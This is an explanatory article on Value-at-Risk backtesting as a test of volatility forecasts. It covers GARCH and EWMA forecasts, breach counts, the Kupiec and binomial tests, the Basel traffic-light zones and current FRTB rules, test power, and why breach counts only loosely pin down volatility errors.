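# Value-at-Risk backtesting as a test of volatility forecasts, and what too many or too few breaches mean

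## From a volatility forecast to a countable breach

Value-at-Risk backtesting checks forecasts of financial risk against what markets later did. A bank or researcher forecasts how widely tomorrow's return may vary and turns that forecast into a daily loss limit that the portfolio is expected to exceed on a known share of days, such as one in a hundred. They then count the breaches, the days when losses exceed the limit. Too many breaches suggest that the forecasts understated the risk, and too few suggest that they overstated it. Bank supervisors have used the method since the 1990s to judge how far they can rely on banks' own risk models.

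### Volatility

A portfolio's daily return is the percentage change in its value over one trading day. Volatility is the standard deviation of that return, which measures how far returns typically are from their mean. A volatility forecast predicts the standard deviation of the next day's return from information available beforehand. If the forecast is 1% and returns follow a normal distribution, about two in three returns should be within one percentage point of the mean.

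Volatility changes over time in a partly predictable way. In his Nobel lecture, *Risk and Volatility*, Engle (2004) names three features found almost everywhere in returns on risky assets. Returns are nearly unpredictable, they include a surprising number of extreme values ("fat tails"), and both the extremes and the quiet periods cluster. Engle attributes the clusters to news, which moves prices and arrives in bunches, for example during wars, elections or economic distress. After a turbulent week, the next day is therefore likely to be turbulent too, although nobody can tell in which direction prices will move.

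A volatility forecast is hard to check because no one can observe a day's true volatility. The forecast describes the width of a distribution of possible returns, but the day provides only one draw from that distribution. A fall of 2% is unremarkable if volatility was 2% and rare if it was 0.8%, but it can happen in both cases.

Pooling many days only partly helps. The standard deviation of the last month's returns is noisy, and a standard deviation taken over the last several years includes days that no longer resemble the present. Engle also raises a logical objection to this older method, known as historical volatility. The method assumes one constant variance for the year ending today and a different constant variance for the year ending yesterday, although the two years share nearly all their days.

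Value-at-Risk avoids this problem by converting a volatility forecast, such as 1.2%, into a loss threshold, such as 2.79%. Although yesterday's volatility can't be observed, anyone can check whether yesterday's loss exceeded the threshold.

### Value-at-Risk

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed with probability p over a stated horizon, here one day. The probability p is the target breach rate and equals one minus the confidence level, so a 99% VaR has a p of 1%. By convention, VaR is written as a positive number even though it represents a loss. A 99% VaR marks where the worst 1% of days begin but does not measure how large the losses on those days are.

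The link to volatility takes a few lines of algebra. Write the next day's return as r = μ + σz, where μ is the forecast mean, σ is the forecast volatility and z is the standardised return, that is, the return minus its forecast mean, divided by the forecast volatility. The loss is −r, so the VaR has to satisfy

P(−r > VaR) = p.

Substituting for r and rearranging gives

P(z < −(VaR + μ)/σ) = p.

Now let k be the number for which z falls below −k with probability p. Then (VaR + μ)/σ must equal k, and

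VaR = kσ − μ.

The quantile multiplier k is the number of forecast standard deviations between the mean and the limit. For a normal distribution, k is 2.33 at 99% confidence and 1.64 at 95%.

If the forecast volatility for a day is 1.2% and the forecast mean is zero, the 99% VaR under a normal distribution is 2.326 × 1.2% = 2.79%, or about $27,900 on a $1,000,000 portfolio. A loss of 3% that day would be a breach, but a loss of 2.5% would not. Raising the forecast mean to 0.05% would lower the VaR only to 2.74%, so the mean matters little at a daily horizon.

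The multiplier matters much more. Engle (2001), in *GARCH 101*, calculated a one-day 99% VaR for a $1,000,000 portfolio on March 23, 2000, just before a steep fall in share prices. The portfolio held 50% Nasdaq shares, 30% Dow Jones shares and 20% ten-year Treasury bonds. Its forecast volatility was 1.46%, against an average of 0.83% over the previous ten years. With the multiplier from the normal distribution, the VaR was $33,977. But the portfolio's past standardised returns had fatter tails than the normal distribution, and when Engle took the multiplier from those returns, the same volatility forecast gave a VaR of $39,996, about 18% more.

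### Three forecasting methods

GARCH stands for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, where the last word means a variance that changes. Tim Bollerslev introduced it in 1986 as an extension of Engle's own ARCH model. In the simplest version, GARCH(1,1), tomorrow's variance (the square of volatility) is

σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + α(rₜ − μ)² + βσ²ₜ,

where (rₜ − μ)² is today's squared surprise and σ²ₜ is the variance forecast for today. The forecaster estimates ω, α and β by maximum likelihood, a search for the values that make the past returns most probable. The forecast is then a weighted average of three variances: the long-run average ω/(1 − α − β), the forecast for today, and today's squared surprise. In an example from Engle, the long-run volatility is 1%, the forecast for today was 2% and the surprise turned out to be 3%. With weights of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08, which suit daily data,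 the new variance is 0.02 × 1 + 0.90 × 4 + 0.08 × 9 = 4.34, and its square root gives a volatility forecast of 2.08%. For the portfolio of March 2000 the estimates of α and β were 0.077 and 0.905. Their sum is so close to one that a gap between the forecast variance and its long-run level would take about 38 trading days to halve.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) leaves out the long-run level:

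σ²ₜ₊₁ = λσ²ₜ + (1 − λ)(rₜ − μ)².

The investment bank J.P. Morgan popularized this method through its RiskMetrics service, and the Python library arch still uses 0.94 as the default λ. With λ fixed in advance, there is nothing to estimate. Each squared return loses 6% of its remaining weight per day, so its influence halves in about 11 days. With the inputs from Engle's example, the variance forecast is 0.94 × 4 + 0.06 × 9 = 4.30, which gives a volatility of 2.07%, almost the same as the GARCH forecast. The two methods differ more after a long calm spell, when an EWMA forecast can fall to the volatility of recent returns, while the constant ω keeps the GARCH forecast higher.

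Historical simulation estimates VaR without forecasting volatility. The forecaster sorts the returns from a past window and reads the VaR off the worst 1%, which is roughly the fifth-largest loss in a window of 500 returns. Any fat tails in the window pass directly into the VaR, so the method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It does assume that tomorrow is equally likely to resemble any day in the window, which makes the VaR depend heavily on the window chosen. For the same portfolio and date, Engle obtained a VaR of $22,477 from ten years of returns, $24,653 from the last year and $35,159 from the first twelve weeks of 2000. The last figure comes from fewer than 60 returns, so it depends almost entirely on the one or two worst days.

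### Breaches and their expected number

A breach is a day whose loss exceeds the VaR forecast for it. Other names in the literature are exception, violation, exceedance and hit. For each test day t the breach indicator equals 1 if −rₜ > VaRₜ and 0 otherwise. Danielsson (2025), in *Backtesting And Stresstesting*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, illustrates it with ten days:

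| Day | Return | VaR | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | −5.2 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 6 | −3.7 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 7 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.2 | 2.4 | 0 |

The indicator discards a lot of information. The loss of 5.2 on day 3 counts the same as the loss of 2.1 on day 1, which exceeded the limit by only 0.2. The gain of 4.1 on day 7 does not count, although it is as informative about volatility as a loss of the same size.

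If the VaR forecasts are right, every day has a breach probability of p, and the expected number of breaches over T test days is pT. For a 99% VaR, that means 2.5 breaches in a year of 250 trading days and 20 in 2,000 days. A count x above pT is called overbreaching and suggests that the forecasts understated risk, while a count below pT is called underbreaching and suggests that they overstated it. x can also differ from pT by chance, so a small difference is weak evidence that the forecasts are wrong.

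### The backtest loop

To produce enough forecasts to count, the analyst replays the past one day at a time. Danielsson sets this up with ten years of daily returns, numbered 1 to 2,500, and an estimation window of W = 500 days:

1. Fit the model to the returns of days 1 to 500.
2. Forecast the volatility of day 501 and convert it into a VaR.
3. Observe the return of day 501.
4. Record a 1 if the loss exceeds the VaR and a 0 if it does not.
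5. Move the window forward by one day, to days 2 to 501, and repeat the steps for day 502.

The loop ends with day 2,500 and yields T = 2,000 forecasts, so a 99% VaR should produce about 20 breaches. Historical simulation uses the same loop, except that the analyst replaces the first two steps by reading the VaR directly from the window.

The VaR for day 501 may use only data up to day 500. Otherwise the test measures how well the model describes data it was fitted to, which is much easier than forecasting. Engle tested a VaR model both ways. Within the ten-year estimation sample, losses exceeded the VaR on about 1% of days, as expected for days used to fit the model. Over the next year and a quarter, while the Nasdaq fell heavily, they exceeded it once, against an expected count, pT, of about three. Engle called the VaR slightly conservative, but the evidence is thin, because a correct VaR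 would give one breach or none over that period about 18% of the time if breaches are independent. Engle also kept the parameters fixed and only updated the forecast each day with the latest return, whereas Danielsson's loop refits the model daily. This choice can change the number of breaches.

Even when each forecast in a backtest uses only earlier data, the analyst already knows how the market moved and can adjust the model until its record looks good, as Danielsson points out. A bank that reports its VaR before the trading day begins cannot do this.

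### Origin in bank risk measurement

Banks turned to VaR because they needed a single measure of risk for very different positions. Holton (2002), in *History of Value-at-Risk*, describes trading firms in which each desk had its own risk measures and nobody could add them up. J.P. Morgan built a firm-wide VaR system in the late 1980s, and from 1990 a report for its daily 4:15 p.m. Treasury meeting listed VaR beside the day's profits and losses. In July 1993 the Group of 30, a body of senior financiers, regulators and academics, recommended that derivatives dealers measure their market risk with VaR. J.P. Morgan released RiskMetrics free of charge in October 1994. Holton sees no technical breakthrough in it, but credits it with bringing VaR to a wide audience.

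In 1993, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which central banks and regulators from the main industrial countries agree on capital rules, proposed a standard formula for the capital banks must hold against market risk. Commentators objected that many banks already had better models. The Committee's revised proposal of 1995 let banks calculate the requirement from their own VaR, subject to approval. The Committee adopted it in 1996, with effect from 1998.

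Under such a rule, a bank that understates its VaR also lowers its capital requirement, so supervisors needed a way to check banks' VaR figures. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) required banks to count, every quarter, the breaches of a one-day 99% VaR over the latest twelve months, about 250 trading days. The count placed each bank in a green, yellow or red zone, which helped determine its capital requirement.

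The capital requirement rested on a ten-day VaR, but the Basle Committee chose a one-day VaR for the test because trading positions change too much in ten days for a meaningful comparison. Even within one day, trades made after the VaR calculation can cause a breach unrelated to the risk model, and fee income can offset a loss that would otherwise have counted as a breach. The Committee therefore urged banks to develop two versions of the test, one using actual profits and losses and one using the hypothetical result of leaving the previous evening's positions unchanged. The hypothetical version is the cleaner test of a volatility forecast, and researchers who work with a share index or a portfolio of fixed proportions, as Engle did, are in effect running it.

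## Comparing the breach count with the expected count

A correct 99% VaR model produces 2.5 breaches on average in 250 trading days, but it may produce none in one year and five in the next. To interpret a count, the analyst needs to know how often a correct model would produce one at least that far from 2.5 by chance.

### The binomial distribution

Suppose that each of the T test days has a breach probability of p and that breaches on different days are independent, so that a breach today leaves tomorrow's probability unchanged. One particular sequence of days with x breaches then has the probability pˣ(1 − p)ᵀ⁻ˣ: a factor of p for each breach and a factor of 1 − p for each other day. Many sequences contain x breaches. Their number, written C(T, x), is T!/(x!(T − x)!), and adding up their probabilities gives

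P(X = x) = C(T, x) pˣ(1 − p)ᵀ⁻ˣ.

If breaches are independent and each day has probability p of one, the number of breaches in T days follows a binomial distribution with mean pT and standard deviation √(Tp(1 − p)). With T = 250 and p = 1%, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.57, so chance alone moves the count by more than half its expected value in a typical year.

The formula doesn't depend on the shape of the return distribution or the path of volatility. Campbell's survey for the Federal Reserve, *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (2005), counts this as the main advantage of breach counts over scores that also use the size of the losses. The analyst has to assume a distribution of profits and losses to decide when such a score is too high, so a bad score may only mean that the assumption was wrong.

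When breaches cluster instead of occurring independently, their count varies more from year to year than the binomial distribution predicts. The formula also treats p as exact, but even a forecaster who has chosen the right model has to estimate its parameters.

### Exact and approximate tests

For a 99% VaR and 250 days, the calculation gives these figures:

| Breaches x | Probability of exactly x | Probability of x or more | Kupiec statistic | z statistic |
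|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 100% | 5.03 | −1.59 |
| 1 | 20.5% | 91.9% | 1.18 | −0.95 |
| 2 | 25.7% | 71.4% | 0.11 | −0.32 |
| 3 | 21.5% | 45.7% | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 13.4% | 24.2% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 6.7% | 10.8% | 1.96 | 1.59 |
| 6 | 2.7% | 4.1% | 3.56 | 2.22 |
| 7 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 5.50 | 2.86 |

In an exact test, the analyst chooses a significance level, usually 5%, and splits it between too many and too few breaches. The test rejects the model if a correct one would have less than a 2.5% chance of producing at least as many breaches as observed, or at most as many. On the high side, rejection starts at seven breaches, because a correct model produces six or more in 4.1% of years. On the low side, the test can never reject, because even a year without a breach has a probability of 8.1%. The test therefore rejects only 1.4% of correct models, a share known as its size. An analyst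 who worries only about understated risk can put the whole 5% on the high side and reject from six breaches, which gives a size of 4.1%. No cut-off gives exactly 5%, because breach counts are whole numbers.

The best-known test of the count comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It compares two explanations of the same record. Under the first, the true breach rate is p. Under the second, it is whatever rate fits the record best, which is the observed rate p̂ = x/T. The statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods:

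LR = 2[x ln(p̂/p) + (T − x) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))].

LR is zero when the observed rate p̂ equals p, because the two explanations then coincide, and it grows as p̂ moves away from p in either direction. If the model is correct and the test is long, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The analyst therefore rejects the model when LR is above 3.84.

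With seven breaches in 250 days, p̂ is 2.8% and

LR = 2[7 ln(0.028/0.01) + 243 ln(0.972/0.99)] = 2[7.21 − 4.46] = 5.50,

so the test rejects. With six breaches LR is 3.56 and the test doesn't reject. With no breach the first term vanishes, and LR = 2 × 250 × ln(1/0.99) = 5.03, which is again above the cut-off. Kupiec's test thus accepts any count from one to six.

This test wrongly rejects a correct model in about 9.5% of years, rather than the intended 5%, because such a model has no breaches in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%. The discrepancy comes from the chi-squared approximation, which is poor when the expected count is so small. Zero breaches give a test statistic of 5.03. Under the approximation, a value at least that large has a probability of 2.5%, but zero breaches alone have a probability of 8.1%.

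Researchers also disagree about how to treat a year without breaches. Campbell calls the statistic undefined because the formula then contains the logarithm of zero. The value 5.03 relies on the usual convention that zero times the logarithm of zero is zero, which is also the limit as x/T approaches zero. An analyst who leaves out years without a breach, or counts them as passes, lowers the share of correct models rejected from 9.5% to about 1.4%. *Backtesting VaR and ES Under the Magnifying Glass* (Argyropoulos and Panopoulou, 2019) also considers the statistic impossible to compute without breaches. This probably explains why, in its 10,000 simulated return histories, Kupiec's test rejected a correct 99% VaR far less than 5% of the time over one year.

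Campbell suggests a simpler statistic that is always defined:

z = (x − pT)/√(Tp(1 − p)).

The z-test measures how many standard deviations the breach count is from its expected value, and rejects the model when z is beyond ±1.96. Over 250 days, it accepts zero to five breaches and rejects six or more, so it rejects a correct model 4.1% of the time. Three tests with a nominal 5% level therefore give different results for a year with six breaches and for a year with none. At such low counts, the exact probability is safer to report and takes no more work than the approximations.

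### The Basel zones

The Basle Committee did not use any of these tests as a pass mark in its 1996 rules. It found no cut-off that kept the risks of rejecting a correct model and accepting a wrong one both low. The table gives some of its figures for 250 days.

| Reject from | Correct model (1%) rejected | True rate 2% accepted | True rate 3% accepted | True rate 4% accepted | True rate 5% accepted |
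|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 breaches | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 7 breaches | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 breaches | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 45.5% | 19.5% |

With a cut-off of seven breaches, few correct models fail, but a model that covers only 97% of days instead of 99% passes 37.5% of the time. That shortfall is larger than it looks, because under a normal distribution the 99% limit is 2.33 standard deviations from the mean, nearly 25% further than the 97% limit at 1.88. Lowering the cut-off to five rejects most models with 97% coverage, but it also rejects a correct model in about one year out of nine.

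The Committee therefore replaced the single cut-off with three zones. Up to four breaches put a bank in the green zone, where the count is no cause for concern. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where either a correct or an incorrect model could plausibly have produced the count. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where a correct model is almost ruled out. For other test lengths, the yellow zone starts at the lowest count for which a correct model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many breaches or fewer. The red zone starts where this chance reaches 99.99%.

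The yellow zone starts at five breaches because a correct model has five or fewer in 95.9% of years. Since the zone includes five itself, a correct model ends up in the yellow or red zone in 10.8% of years, not 4.1%. The same rule applied to 1,000 days would start the yellow zone at 15 breaches, or 1.5% of days, compared with 2% in the one-year test. The threshold is lower because the breach rate varies less by chance over a longer record.

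The zones determined a multiplier on the bank's capital requirement. The multiplier was 3 in the green zone, with an add-on of 0.40 for five breaches, 0.50 for six, 0.65 for seven, 0.75 for eight, 0.85 for nine and 1.00 in the red zone. The Committee chose the add-ons to bring an understated VaR back to the 99% standard. For example, five breaches in 250 days imply a breach rate of 2%. For a normal distribution, the 99% limit is about 1.14 times the 98% limit, so the correction raises the multiplier of 3 by 14%, or roughly 0.40. Fat tails would require a larger increase, and the Committee says it also took this into account.

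The calculation treats the observed breach rate as the true rate, although five breaches are also quite compatible with a true rate of 1%. For this reason the Committee presumed that a yellow-zone add-on applied unless the bank showed that its model was sound. The bank had to document and explain every breach. The Committee considered a position missing from the system or a wrongly calculated volatility the most serious kind of cause, but it expected even a good model to have some breaches through bad luck or a sudden rise in volatility. Supervisors could also consider how far the losses exceeded the VaR.

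The increase was automatic in the red zone, with a narrow exception. Ten breaches after an abrupt change in markets might have the same cause, and the Committee accepted that they then deserved a different response from ten separate failures. Banks with too few breaches faced no add-on, because supervisors were concerned about understated risk.

### The current Basel rules

The Basel Committee has since replaced VaR as the basis of the capital requirement. Its *MAR33 Internal models approach* requires banks that use their own models to calculate a 97.5% expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For a normal distribution, the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations, nearly the same as the 99% VaR at 2.33. With fatter tails, expected shortfall is larger.

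Banks must nevertheless keep backtesting a one-day 99% VaR over 250 days, and the number of breaches still affects their capital. The Basel Committee's *MAR32 Internal models approach* keeps the boundaries at five and ten breaches and renames the yellow zone amber. The basic multiplier has fallen from 3 to 1.5, but the penalties are almost unchanged in proportion:

| Breaches | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current | Increase over green zone, current |
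|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 | none |
| 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

The statistical argument has not changed either. The Basel Committee's *MAR99 Guidance on use of the internal models approach* reprints the 1996 table of error probabilities for 250 independent days.

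Some counting rules are stricter than before. Banks must now count breaches separately for actual and hypothetical profits and losses, which was only a recommendation in 1996, and the larger count determines the zone. A day for which the bank can't produce a VaR or profit figure counts as a breach. But a bank may leave out a breach caused by a risk factor with too little market data to model, provided it already holds enough separate capital against that factor and the supervisor doesn't object.

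Each trading desk must also pass its own test. A desk with more than 12 breaches of its 99% VaR in twelve months, or more than 30 breaches of its 97.5% VaR, can no longer use the internal model and must calculate its capital requirement with the standardised approach, a formula set by the supervisors. The expected counts for a correct model are 2.5 and 6.25, so both limits are very loose. The Committee's probabilities imply that a desk that breaches its 99% VaR on 5% of days, five times the target rate, would stay within the limit of 12 in about 52% of years.

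The breach count still checks the model, but it no longer tests the quantity that determines the bank's capital requirement. Banks calculate that quantity, expected shortfall, for a period of market stress and for horizons of ten days or longer, while the VaR in the backtest covers one day and uses recent data. A breach count close to the expected number supports the daily forecasts but provides little evidence about the stressed expected shortfall.

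How many banks these rules affect depends on how many use internal models. The Basel Committee set January 2023 as the effective date for its new market-risk rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), but countries are adopting them at different speeds. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which are already subject to the rules, both chose the standardised approach. In May, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that US regulators had proposed their version without a deadline. The older US rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) also has banks count breaches every quarter over the preceding 250 business days.

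A bank that relies entirely on the standardised approach faces no capital penalty for its VaR breaches. In April, British regulators were still reviewing the US and EU proposals before settling their own internal-model rules (Devasabai, 2026, *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*). In the EU, temporary relief granted in June did little to encourage the use of internal models (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). By November, risk managers expected further reform to increase the use of internal models only slightly, and only on certain desks (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

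### Power, confidence level and test length

The power of a test is the share of wrong models it rejects. It depends on how wrong the model is, so any figure for power needs a stated alternative. For a test of volatility forecasts, a natural choice is a forecast that is always 20% too low or always 20% too high.

Suppose that returns are normal and the forecast is 20% too low. The 99% VaR then lies only 0.8 × 2.33 = 1.86 true standard deviations from the mean, and losses exceed it on 3.1% of days instead of 1%. The same error raises the breach rate of a 95% VaR from 5% to 9.4%. If the forecast is 20% too high, the breach rates fall to 0.26% and 2.4%. The binomial distribution then gives the following results for Kupiec's test with the usual cut-off of 3.84:

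| VaR | Test days | Expected breaches | Counts accepted | Correct model rejected | Forecast 20% too low rejected | Forecast 20% too high rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 250 | 2.5 | 1 to 6 | 9.5% | 67% | 52% |
| 95% | 250 | 12.5 | 7 to 19 | 5.9% | 81% | 60% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10 | 5 to 16 | 5.5% | over 99% | 87% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 50 | 38 to 64 | 5.2% | over 99% | over 99% |

A longer test or a lower confidence level helps by increasing the expected number of breaches. Lengthening the test from one year to four helps more than lowering the confidence level from 99% to 95%. The approximation also improves, and the test's actual size comes close to 5%.

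The figure of 52% in the first row makes Kupiec's test look better than it is. Almost all of it comes from years without a breach, which the test rejects even though a correct model has such a year 8.1% of the time. The exact test does not reject these years, so over one year at 99% it has practically no power against a forecast that is 20% too high. At 95%, the exact test rejects five breaches or fewer and detects the same error in 44% of years. Testing the 95% VaR therefore gives an analyst a much better chance of finding overstated risk within a year.

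Smaller errors are much harder to detect. Campbell simulated one-year records with changing volatility and applied Kupiec's test to a 99% VaR that was too low by a fixed percentage. The test rejected the VaR in 69% of the simulations when it was 20% too low, close to the 67% calculated above. It rejected 19.4% when the VaR was 10% too low, so a bank could understate its volatility by a tenth and still pass in about four years out of five. When the VaR was 5% too low, the test rejected 6.3%, barely more than the 5% expected when the VaR is correct.

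Campbell also cites Kupiec's result that a bank reporting its 97% VaR as a 99% VaR has a 65% chance of being detected after one year and about a 90% chance after two. Campbell gives the one-year cut-off as eight breaches, but under the binomial distribution the chance is 65% only if the cut-off is seven. With a cut-off of eight, it would be about 50%.

Overstated risk is harder to detect than understated risk, even in longer tests. In *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, Lopez simulated 500-day tests with a true variance of 1 and models that assumed variances between 0.5 and 1.5. The tests had more power against models that assumed too low a variance, because those models produce more breaches and so provide more evidence. A VaR that is too high produces fewer breaches, and the count cannot fall below zero.

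A year of data is often too short to detect a breach rate of half the target. If the true rate is 0.5% instead of 1%, the probability of no breaches in 250 days is 28.6%, compared with 8.1% under a correct model. Kupiec's test rejects the VaR in about 29% of years, nearly always because there were no breaches, and the exact test almost never rejects it. Even after 1,000 days, Kupiec's test rejects this VaR with a probability of only 44%. A run without breaches must last 368 days before its probability under a correct model falls below 2.5%.

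Argyropoulos and Panopoulou tested a different kind of wrong model. They simulated returns from a fat-tailed GARCH process and forecast VaR by historical simulation with a 250-day window. These forecasts react late to changes in volatility, so they are too low after it rises and too high after it falls. With one year of test data and 99% VaR, most of the tests they compared, including several more elaborate than Kupiec's, rejected the forecasts between 5% and 20% of the time. One reason is that periods with too many breaches can offset periods with too few in the total count. They recommend two years of test data and a confidence level below 99% as the best compromise.

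Testing over four years at 95% is not always suitable, because a long test assumes that the model and the way it fails stay the same throughout. Banks change their models and portfolios, and a supervisor who waits four years for a result leaves an understated VaR in place for most of that time. The Basle Committee chose the latest twelve months because it wanted as many observations as possible but also regular results. These problems matter less for a researcher who tests a fixed forecasting method on a share index, and decades of daily returns are often available.

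Lowering the confidence level to 95% means testing the VaR against losses that happen about once a month. A VaR that is right at that level can still be wrong at 99% if the quantile multiplier is wrong for extreme losses. The Basle Committee acknowledged that the 99% limit is harder to estimate reliably, but kept it because the capital requirement used the same level.

An analyst can also test several VaR levels together. Campbell divided the forecast distribution into four ranges: losses beyond the 99% VaR, losses between the 99% and 95% VaR, losses between the 95% and 90% VaR, and all other results. If the model is correct, 1%, 4%, 5% and 90% of days should fall in these ranges. Pearson's goodness-of-fit statistic adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. When VaR was 10% too low, this test detected the error in 35.9% of Campbell's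 one-year simulations, compared with 19.4% for Kupiec's test. When VaR was 20% too low, the rates were 86.0% and 69.0%. Pearson's test detects more errors because it uses days that the 99% count ignores. However, a model built only for extreme losses may fail the test because of errors in forecasting moderate losses, which matter less to its users.

### The meaning of "not rejected"

Lopez notes that supervisors can call a model "acceptably accurate" when the test does not reject it, and warns that many inaccurate models will pass because the test has low power. Reporting the range of true breach rates that the count does not rule out is more informative. For three breaches in 250 days, the exact test at the 5% level does not reject any true rate from about 0.25% to 3.5%. That range includes the 1% target, but also a quarter of the target and three times the target. With ten breaches in 1,000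 days, the range narrows to between 0.5% and 1.8%.

Even when a test does not reject the intended breach rate, the result is evidence against rates that would probably have produced more breaches. If the true rate were 5%, only 0.1% of years would have three or fewer breaches. The figure would be 5.7% of years at a true rate of 3%, and 26.2% at 2%. An analyst who has seen three breaches in a year can therefore practically rule out a rate of 5% and consider 3% unlikely, but cannot distinguish 2% from the intended 1%.

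## What a breach count can say about the volatility forecast

A breach rate close to the target is evidence that the VaR forecasts are right. It is weaker evidence that the volatility forecast is right, because each VaR forecast also depends on a forecast mean and a quantile multiplier. The breach count tests a joint hypothesis about all three, so an error in one can offset an error in another and go undetected.

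### From the breach rate to the volatility forecast

To conclude from a good count that the volatility forecast is right, an analyst has to accept four steps:

1. The observed breach rate is close to p, so the true breach rate is p.
2. The true breach rate is p on average, so the breach probability is p every day.
3. The breach probability on a given day is p, so that day's VaR is right.
4. That day's VaR is right, so the volatility forecast in it is right.

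Estimating the true breach rate from the observed one requires a long test, because a single year of data is consistent with a wide range of true rates.

However long the test is, a volatility forecast can produce the expected breach rate and still be wrong on individual days. Suppose that returns are normal and that true volatility is 0.8% on half of the days and 1.2% on the other half. A forecaster who predicts 1.07% every day is 34% too high on the calm days and 11% too low on the turbulent ones. Losses exceed the 99% VaR on about 0.1% of the calm days and 1.9% of the turbulent days, so the breach rate averages the expected 1% even though the forecast is wrong every day. If turbulent days come in clusters, the timing of the breaches may reveal the error.

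The third step is valid as long as the test uses the portfolio for which the bank calculated the VaR. For a continuous return distribution, only one loss level is exceeded with probability p.

The last step is the weakest. Write μ̂, σ̂ and k̂ for the forecaster's mean, volatility and multiplier, and μ, σ and k for the true values. The VaR is right whenever

k̂σ̂ − μ̂ = kσ − μ.

This is one equation with three unknowns, so a correct VaR does not imply that σ̂ equals σ.

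The mean daily return is too small to affect the breach count much. Pafka and Kondor, in *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets*, put it at about 0.02% for a typical share market, against a standard deviation of 0.95%. With these figures and normal returns, ignoring the mean lowers the breach rate of a 99% VaR only from 1% to about 0.95%.

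Breaches can test only the product k̂σ̂, the multiplier times the volatility forecast. If a forecaster raises the multiplier by 12% and lowers every volatility forecast by 11%, the VaR stays practically the same every day, and so do the breaches. No test of those breaches can distinguish the two models.

### Volatility errors under a normal distribution

If the multiplier is right and the mean is negligible, a breach count does measure the volatility forecast. For normal returns, the breach probability is

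P(breach) = Φ(−kσ̂/σ),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. When the forecast is 10% too low, the 99% limit lies only 0.9 × 2.326 = 2.09 true standard deviations from the mean, and losses exceed it on 1.8% of days. Other errors give these rates:

| Volatility forecast | Breach rate, 99% VaR | Breach rate, 95% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 30% too low | 5.2% | 12.5% |
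| 20% too low | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| 10% too low | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| 5% too low | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| Correct | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 5% too high | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| 10% too high | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 20% too high | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 30% too high | 0.1% | 1.6% |

An analyst can also use the table in reverse, to estimate the error in the volatility forecast from the number of breaches, as the Basle Committee in effect did when it set its add-ons. Five breaches in 250 days, for example, correspond to a volatility forecast about 12% too low.

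The same conversion shows that a breach count gives only a rough estimate of the error in the volatility forecast. After three breaches in 250 days, the exact test does not reject any breach rate from 0.25% to 3.5%, so the forecast could be anywhere from 21% too high to 22% too low. After ten breaches in 1,000 days, it could still be anywhere from 11% too high to 10% too low. Both ranges assume normal returns and a forecast error that stays the same throughout the test.

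### A perfect volatility forecast with the wrong multiplier

Suppose the volatility forecast is exactly right every day, but standardised returns follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has fatter tails. The forecaster doesn't know this and uses the normal multiplier. Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, use this case to check whether breach tests can detect a wrong distribution when the mean and volatility are correct.

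They scale the distribution to have a variance of one, the same as the normal distribution they compare it with. The true multiplier at 99% is then 2.61, about 12% above the normal 2.33. At 97.5% the two are almost equal, at 1.99 and 1.96. At 95% the true multiplier is lower than the normal one, at 1.56 compared with 1.64. Since the variance is fixed, a distribution with more extreme returns must also have more returns close to the mean and fewer at moderate distances.

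The next table gives the resulting breach rates. Its third column shows the volatility error that an analyst who assumed normal returns would infer from each rate.

| VaR | Breach rate, volatility exactly right | Error inferred under normality | Breach rate, volatility 12% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.9% | 10% too high | 6.2% |
| 95% | 4.4% | 4% too high | 3.2% |
| 97.5% | 2.6% | 1% too low | 1.8% |
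| 99% | 1.5% | 7% too low | 1.0% |
| 99.5% | 1.0% | 10% too low | 0.7% |

Over 2,000 days, the perfect forecast produces about 30 breaches of the 99% VaR instead of the expected 20, and about 87 breaches of the 95% VaR instead of the expected 100. An analyst who looks only at the 99% VaR would raise a volatility forecast that needs no correction, and one who looks only at the 95% VaR would lower it.

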